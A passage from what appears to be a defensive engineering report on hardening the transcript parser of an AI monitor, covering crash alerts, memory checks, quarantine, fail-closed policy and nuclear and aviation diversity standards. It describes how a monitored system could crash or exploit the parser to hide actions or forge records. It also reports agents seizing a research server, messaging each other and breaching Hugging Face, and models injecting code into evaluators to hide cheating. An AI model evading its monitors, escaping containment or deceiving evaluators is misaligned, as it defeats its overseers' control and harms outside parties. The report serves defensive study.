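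Lambert searched the code but couldn't find the new flaw. He took the report to a colleague, who was reluctant to move an engineer from a confirmed vulnerability to what might be a false alarm. The colleague examined the report himself and found the flaw after a couple of days. The flaw let an attacker take over a Windows computer through the network without a password, and a worm could use it to spread.

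Microsoft released the fix, MS08-067, outside its normal monthly schedule, and about 400 million machines received it within a week. Many others stayed unpatched, and the Conficker worm later used the flaw to help infect about ten million computers, according to the podcast.

The crash reports revealed the attack and its spread from Malaysia to Japan and Singapore, but Lambert couldn't tell how large it was because he didn't know whether one attempt in 100 or one in 1,000 caused a crash. He thinks a more reliable exploit might have stayed hidden for years. Other sources of evidence had revealed little. In an interview published by the security company LevelBlue, one of the responders recalls that Microsoft's huge malware collection contained very few samples that used the flaw.

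Crash reports have also helped defenders find attacks and flaws in other cases. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) describes how the company Websense found several new targeted attacks, including one on a mobile network operator, by looking for crashes from failed attempts to exploit a flaw in Internet Explorer. In 2015, a researcher posted a screenshot of a Windows crash without naming the flaw. Microsoft's *Tales from the MSRC from pixels to POC* (2017) explains that a few matching crash reports helped its engineers confirm where to look, and they reproduced the crash in less than 24 hours.

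An AI monitor's operator is less likely to see a failed attempt. The attackers in 2008 used one tool against many computers, and some attempts failed. A monitored system has only one monitor to attack and may be able to practise on a copy of the parser first. But the operator has the complete transcript, whereas Lambert had to work from a record of the crashed program's memory. A simple, well-tested parser should also crash very rarely, like the DNS server, which makes each crash more informative.

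### Sampled memory checks

Many memory errors don't cause a crash. For example, a parser may read a few bytes past the end of a buffer and continue with the wrong data. *GWP-ASan* (Serebryany, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of tools that detect such errors in programs already in use.

The tools randomly sample a small fraction of the memory blocks a program requests. They place each sampled block on its own page (the unit in which a processor controls access to memory), with an inaccessible page on either side. When the program releases the block, the tools make its page inaccessible too. The processor raises a fault if the program accesses memory past the edge of the page or uses the block after releasing it. The tools then report where the program obtained, released and misused the block.

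A debugging tool from 1987 did this for every block, but it could use 100 times as much memory. Sampling reduces the overhead to almost nothing. Meta's version, for example, checks one block in 1,000 by default.

Google's developers fixed at least 2,250 bugs that the tool had found in server software between 2019 and 2023. In Chrome, the tool led to 271 bug reports. Developers judged 65% of these bugs to be possibly exploitable, and about 80% of the reports came before any other report of the same crash. At Apple, failure to diagnose the bug led developers to close only 13 of 3,748 reports.

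Serebryany and colleagues state that the tool is not a security mitigation, because it has a very low chance of catching any particular error. If an exploit misuses a single block and the tool checks one in 1,000, the exploit has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the check. If ordinary traffic triggers the same bug 10,000 times, the chance that the tool detects it at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

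Sampling is therefore good at finding bugs that occur often, before an attacker uses them, but much worse at finding rare ones. About half of the bugs in the data from Google's servers, Android and Chrome appeared only once, and Serebryany and colleagues suspect that many others never appeared.

An attacker may also be able to make detection less likely. These tools can check only a limited number of blocks at a time (16 on Android), so a transcript that made the parser hold on to many blocks might use up that limit. The Linux kernel's version takes samples at fixed time intervals so that a malicious program can't control the sampling rate.

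AddressSanitizer checks every memory access rather than a sample, but it is too slow for most software in use. A monitor that spends several seconds on each transcript has time to run a second worker with an AddressSanitizer build of the parser. That worker reads the same bytes in its own sandbox and can report a memory error even if the exploit works perfectly on the normal parser.

### Harmless and hostile crashes

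How much a crash alert tells the operator depends on how often harmless transcripts crash the parser. Let h be the fraction of transcripts that contain an exploit, c the chance that such a transcript causes a crash, and b the chance that a harmless one does. The probability that a given crash came from an attack is

P(attack | crash) = hc / (hc + (1 − h)b).

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts a month, ten of them contain exploits, and half of those exploits crash the parser. The table compares two parsers that differ in how often harmless transcripts crash them.

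| | Fragile parser | Robust parser |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless transcripts that cause a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Harmless crashes a month | 100 | 1 |
| Hostile crashes a month | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that a crash is hostile | 4.8% | 83% |
| Review time at 30 minutes per crash | 52.5 hours | 3 hours |

With the fragile parser, reviewers would dismiss about 20 false alarms for every real one, and they might stop looking carefully. Fixing the bugs behind harmless crashes makes the alerts more useful and removes flaws an attacker might exploit. Neither column includes the five exploits that didn't cause a crash.

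Repeated crashes from one system can be stronger evidence than a single crash. If a system sends 1,000 harmless transcripts a month to the fragile parser and its crashes are independent, the chance of three or more crashes in a month is about one in 6,500. Independence is doubtful, though, because a system that often uses the same unusual tool may trigger the same harmless bug repeatedly.

### Exploits that raise no alert

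An exploit that doesn't crash the worker may produce none of these signals. The worker can stay within its limits, make only permitted system calls and return a false record in the correct format. A month without alerts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked the monitor.

The cross-check, or a later run with a repaired parser, can still expose such an attack. The monitor could also have a tripwire, such as a false password in the worker's memory that no legitimate program uses. Any attempt to log in with it would show that someone had taken data from the worker. The tripwire would not catch an attacker who only wanted to change one record. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, although it gives no details.

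The alerts can fail without anyone noticing. An operator should regularly send one test transcript that crashes a worker, one that makes it exceed its time limit and one that makes it attempt a forbidden system call, and check that each produces an alert. OpenAI is introducing automated tests for a similar purpose.

### Quarantine and replay

After an alert, the supervisor should first quarantine the transcript. It already has the raw bytes and their hash, so it only needs to stop other programs from opening the file, including those that make thumbnails or build search indexes. It should also save the parser's version and the cause of the alert.

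The supervisor then discards the worker, along with any files or caches the worker could write to. The decision stage should not trust records that the worker returned before it crashed, because hostile code may have produced some of them and then crashed the worker.

An investigator can then replay the transcript in a separate analyser, a confined machine with no credentials or network connection. The analyser should run the same version of the parser several times with different memory layouts, then the fully checked build, and finally parsers from other developers. If another parser can read the transcript, the decision stage gets a provisional record to score while the investigation continues.

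If the checked build reports a memory error, the parser has a flaw that needs fixing, whether or not the transcript was an attack. A repeatable crash without a memory error is more likely to be an ordinary bug. If the transcript doesn't crash the parser on replay, the investigator should still keep it. The original crash may have come from faulty hardware, but it may also have come from an exploit that depends on a memory layout the replay didn't reproduce.

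### Whether to stop the monitored system

During the investigation, the operator has to decide whether to stop the monitored system (failing closed) or let it continue without effective monitoring (failing open).

Failing open gives a hostile system an obvious way to evade the monitor. It can put a harmful action in the same transcript as data that crashes the parser, or crash the parser first and act while it restarts. Android has a mode that fails open for apps. When GWP-ASan detects a memory error, Android records a report, turns the tool off and lets the app repeat the faulty operation. This makes sense for a phone whose owner doesn't want apps to crash after an update, but it would leave a monitor's parser running with corrupted memory.

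The main objection to failing closed is that a hostile system could halt work whenever it liked. The harm is small if only its own run stops, because such a system could usually disrupt that run anyway by refusing its task or doing it badly. A rule that stopped every run would give one system far more power, because it could also halt the work of all the others.

Harmless crashes also cause little lost working time under the narrower rule. In the earlier example, the fragile parser crashes 105 times a month. If each crash stops one run for 30 minutes and each transcript covers ten minutes of work, the pauses take up about 0.03% of total working time. The reviewers' 52.5 hours are the larger burden.

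The objection is stronger when outsiders can supply data that crashes the parser, because a website's owner could then stop every agent that visits. A service that depends on those agents might find this unacceptable. One compromise is to let an affected agent take only easily reversible actions, such as reading files it already has, until another parser has read the transcript. Until then, the agent would have no network access and could not delete anything.

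OpenAI's investigation provides some evidence that models might deliberately attack the software that reads their output. During training and testing, the models behind the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to hide that they had cheated, including by injecting malicious code into the evaluator's container and printing text meant to mislead the evaluator. OpenAI also observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but found that none had altered the logs its monitors read. It found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

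### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The weeks before the breach show that an alert protects only if someone has to act on it. On 26 June 2026, agents in a hacking test took administrator control of Artifactory, the package server in OpenAI's research environment. The next day, a security tool reported scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the test didn't need to stop.

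The agents kept their access and continued to use Artifactory heavily until it became unavailable late on 4 July. An alert the next day led to a more thorough investigation, which found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't recognise how significant the message board was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

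Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the public Internet through Artifactory again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert, on 19 July, led its staff to evidence linking its agents to the breach.

These alerts came from network and service monitoring rather than a parser, but they match two of the signals a monitor would use, since the scan was forbidden activity and the outage was a crash. The responders found real misuse in both cases. They let the test continue after the scan, and after the outage they repaired the server but soon let the same kind of agent use it again.

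OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The network alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so an earlier warning would not have been enough without a different decision.

Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. The 27 June alert would have met this standard because responders had already confirmed the misuse. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time.

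## What standards and safety-critical industries require

Rules for government computers, nuclear plants and aircraft already cover isolation and software diversity (running several versions of the same software), though they were not written with AI monitors in mind. Most of these rules call for some form of isolation. They usually make diversity optional and leave the designer to argue for its value.

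### NIST's security baselines

US federal agencies select protections for their computers from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The catalogue calls each protection a control and gives it a short code. A companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists the minimum controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, where impact is the harm a failure could do. An agency starts from the list for its system and can then adjust it. Private companies, including AI developers, can follow the catalogue voluntarily.

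Six of the controls bear on an ingestion stage. The table shows which of NIST's baselines include each one.

| Control | What it calls for | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation (SC-39) | A separate execution domain for each running process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Only the access that a user or process needs for its task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heterogeneity (SC-29) | Diverse technologies for components the organisation chooses | No | No | No |
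| Detonation chambers (SC-44) | An isolated place to open or run suspicious material | No | No | No |
| One-way flow (AC-4(7)) | Hardware that lets data travel in one direction only | No | No | No |
| Independent filtering (AC-4(27)) | Redundant, independent content filters for each type of data | No | No | No |

Process isolation is the only one of the six controls in every baseline. It is also the easiest to provide, because ordinary operating systems already do it. The control doesn't require splitting one program into two, so a monitor could comply even if it parsed transcripts in the same process that held its credentials. Least privilege comes closer to requiring privilege separation. Hugging Face's dataset workers would probably have failed that control, because they held production credentials they didn't need for reading files.

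A detonation chamber is meant for suspicious email attachments and programs. The nearest equivalent in an AI monitor is the confined analyser that replays quarantined transcripts.

NIST recommends heterogeneity as protection against common-mode failures, including those caused by supply-chain attacks. It also warns that more diversity adds complexity and management work, which can lead to mistakes. An organisation can require heterogeneity for a particular kind of system by writing an overlay, a baseline adapted to one technology or use. NIST began developing overlays for AI systems in 2025. An overlay for AI monitors could require diverse parsers, which the general baselines leave out.

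### Transfers between security domains

Cross-domain systems move data between networks with different levels of trust, such as an open network and a classified one. Like an ingestion stage, they must read files that an attacker may have written.

The independent-filtering control in NIST's catalogue applies to these systems and comes close to requiring N-version parsing. Filters count as independent only if they use different code bases and supporting libraries and run in separate processes. NIST's example is a pair of JPEG filters built on libraries from different vendors. These requirements rule out hidden shared components that can make two parsers fail together.

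However, the control doesn't require a comparison of how the filters interpret a transcript. Two filters can both accept a transcript with a duplicate key but extract different commands from it, so a monitor that adopted this control would still need a comparator.

Guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the same problem is advisory. Its transform-and-verify pattern relies on a small verifier for a simple format, so it does not need a second parser for the complex format.

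### Nuclear instrumentation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with shared software faults for decades. A reactor has several copies of its safety equipment in case one breaks, but a bug in their shared software can disable them all at once. The NRC calls this a common-cause failure. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, asked manufacturers to look for such failures as early as 1969.

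One regulation requires a reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, and one of them must use control rods. For protection systems in general, the regulations call for techniques such as diversity only "to the extent practical".

Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the Commission on behalf of its staff to let applicants use risk assessments to justify their digital system designs, including those with no diverse automatic system. The Commission approved the policy change with edits in May 2023.

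NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) explains how staff apply the new policy. An applicant must identify and analyse the possible common-cause failures, then show that each one can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it adds no significant risk. Diversity is one way to prevent or mitigate a failure. If the failure is a significant risk and the applicant can't show that another technique is adequate, "a diverse means must be provided". The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are unlikely to share the fault, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

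The required effort depends on the possible consequences of a failure. Staff expect a more rigorous assessment of the reactor shutdown system than of the control room's cooling equipment, because operators can deal with a warm room in other ways.

If an applicant relies on diversity, each version must be able to perform the safety function without the others. The versions can't share resources, such as memory or power supplies, whose failure could defeat that function, or engineering or maintenance tools that could damage all of them. Regular checks must confirm that each version still works. Three parsers in separate sandboxes would not meet this standard if a single build system compiled and updated them all, because an attacker who controlled that system could change every parser at once.

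Applicants can instead test a system exhaustively, but this works only for very simple designs. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. Even the 12-byte record header from the earlier example has 2⁹⁶ possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Code that combines yes-or-no answers from two comparators has only four possible inputs, so a developer can test it completely if it keeps no memory of earlier answers.

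The NRC also accepts a backup that performs a different function from the system it protects, and the backup need not meet the full standard for safety equipment. Another possible technique is a watchdog timer, independent of the main software, that puts equipment in a safe state when it runs out. An AI monitor could use a similar timer to stop the monitored system if the decision stage no longer sends output.

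NRC staff also consider faults that make equipment act when it shouldn't. Operators may take longer to correct a cooling system that starts only partly while its display shows success than one that doesn't start at all. A monitor's parser has the same problem, because a plausible false record is harder to notice than a crash.

This policy deals with accidental design defects, so it offers less guidance on deliberate attacks. When an applicant describes cybersecurity features, the staff check only that they don't make the safety system less reliable. The staff would accept a hardware device that carries data in one direction as a way to block electronic access to that system. The policy is still developing, and NRC released *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* as a two-volume draft in March 2026.

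### Aviation

Aircraft developers can get formal credit for diversity, but only under conditions. They assign each function or component a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, reproduces a simplified table from ARP4754A, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. It shows how independent components can reduce the level:

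| Worst effect of a failure | Single component | Independent components, first option | Independent components, second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, the others no lower than C | Two at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, the others no lower than D | Two at C |
| Major | C | One at C | Two at D |

If the table gives no level for a further component, the developer sets that level by the worst effect the component's own errors could have. Two independent components at level B can replace one at level A. Level B is less demanding, so the developer can save some of the cost of the second component.

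DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) summarises the changes from the previous edition. It is a guide for the US aviation regulator's engineers and does not set policy. DO-178C lists the verification of "multiple-version dissimilar software" among its alternative methods, alongside exhaustive input testing. A developer who wants to use an alternative method has to agree its effect on the rest of the process with the regulator "on a case-by-case basis".

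The developer also has to justify the alternative. DO-178C suggests an assurance case, a written argument that links the evidence to each safety claim. The FAA says its engineers will generally need help from technical specialists to evaluate one.

DO-178C also requires reviewers to confirm that a component can protect itself from incorrect input when it receives data from a less critical one. The same situation arises when a monitor's parser passes data to its decision stage.

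Pothon mainly discusses software tools, such as generators that turn a design into source code. A generator for the most critical software normally needs approval at the most demanding of five levels if nobody checks its output. A developer can instead build a second generator and a program that compares their outputs. In Pothon's analysis, the first generator then needs no approval, and the second generator and the comparison program need approval only at the least demanding level.

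The comparison checks only some of the code's required properties, so the developer still has to check the rest, including how long the code takes to run. The finished software also needs as much testing as it would without the comparison.

Pothon counts two tools as dissimilar only if they share no libraries and neither can change the other's output. Two tools written in the same language may not qualify, because they could inherit an error from the same compiler. Two Python parsers from different teams therefore might not count as dissimilar.

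### Why diversity gets judged case by case

Developers can show that two programs have different authors, libraries and compilers, but it is much harder to show that those authors will not misunderstand the same part of a specification. Many authors did so in the 1986 and 2026 experiments.

The NRC has a method for scoring how diverse a system is, but according to its guidance, nobody has benchmarked the method and applicants shouldn't rely on it alone. NRC staff state that traditional design analysis can't predict the likelihood of common-cause failures in digital systems, although engineers can analyse their effects. That is why the policy covers the effects of a shared fault as well as the designer's efforts to avoid it.

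Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the ways developers try to make software versions more diverse and were equally cautious, finding that existing knowledge didn't support any strong general recommendations. Members of an aviation software forum disagreed so much about Pothon's topic that the proposal for a joint paper was withdrawn, and he published his own view instead.

Case-by-case approval suits nuclear plants and aircraft because a regulator examines each design before anyone uses it. An AI developer that runs its own monitor may have no outside reviewer to question its claim that three parsers are independent. The developer would also need stronger evidence for that claim, since an attacker can search for inputs on which all three parsers fail.

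### OpenAI's plans after the July 2026 breach

OpenAI's report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face is the most detailed recent statement from an AI developer. It concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. These should cover prevention, detection and mitigation, so that a group of agents has to defeat all of them.

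OpenAI also expects models to attack the controls themselves, and calls for further safeguards to prevent, detect and limit such attacks. A monitor is one of these controls, so the same reasoning supports protecting its parser.

OpenAI has begun to apply these principles to its research environment. It requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes, with separate network restrictions at the sandbox and across the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the code can still reach, so that none offers an easier way out. OpenAI assumes in this design that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised.

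Security can also weaken after a system has passed its tests, for example through several unrelated changes over a few weeks. OpenAI therefore plans to use its own models to keep searching for vulnerabilities and to check that important protections still work. A monitor's operator could use the same method to test whether a new parser release reintroduces an old flaw.

The security and monitoring measures in OpenAI's plan don't address how a monitor parses its input. The sandboxing requirement applies to the code that models run, and the monitoring section covers which activity OpenAI will watch and how quickly staff must respond. An ingestion stage isn't meant to run the model's code, so a developer could meet the sandboxing requirement and still parse transcripts in a process that holds valuable credentials.

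### One good parser or several

Designers with a limited budget must choose between improving one parser and adding others. The argument for improving one is that a simpler format, a verified parser and a sandbox have more predictable benefits than extra parsers. Each extra parser would bring its own updates, vulnerabilities and conversion code, the sort of management burden that NIST warns about.

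Designers use several parsers because a sandbox can't stop a single parser from misreading a command. NIST's independent-filtering control addresses this kind of single point of failure. The NRC's policy also supports using several parsers where a false record could do serious harm and the designer can't show that other measures would prevent it.

Computing time is unlikely to decide whether to add parsers. If a monitor model takes three seconds to score a transcript and each parser takes 20 milliseconds, running two extra parsers one after another adds 40 milliseconds, or 1.3% of the total. Running them at the same time adds less delay.

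Maintaining several parsers takes more work than maintaining one. If a transcript format changes six times a year and each change takes two days of work per parser, one parser needs 12 days a year and three need 36. The number of pairs to check for shared libraries also grows, from one pair with two parsers to three pairs with three parsers and ten pairs with five.

False alarms can be an even greater burden. At the illustrative disagreement rate of 0.5% used earlier, a monitor that reads a million transcripts a month could raise up to 5,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, more than two people's full-time work. At a rate of 0.01%, it would take a little over eight hours.

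The format affects how much work a second parser takes and how many errors it can catch. For fixed binary records, a second parser may need only a few dozen lines of code, but it has little to catch if the first parser is verified. For JSON, zip archives and images, it has more to catch. Existing libraries save the team from writing a second parser, but the team still has to convert its output and investigate disagreements.

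Aircraft developers may recover the cost of building two independent components by building them to a lower standard, because under the table they get formal credit for the independence. This method doesn't transfer easily to monitors, because no such table exists for parsers and each parser still needs its own sandbox.

The NRC accepts backups that do a different job, which suggests a simpler option than a second full parser. Software on the sending side, outside the monitored system's control, could hash each command as it runs and send the hashes separately. The decision stage would then hash the commands in the parsed records and compare the two lists. An omitted or altered command would show up as a mismatch, and the check would need no second JSON or zip parser. It would miss false records of anything without a hash, such as a misread screenshot.
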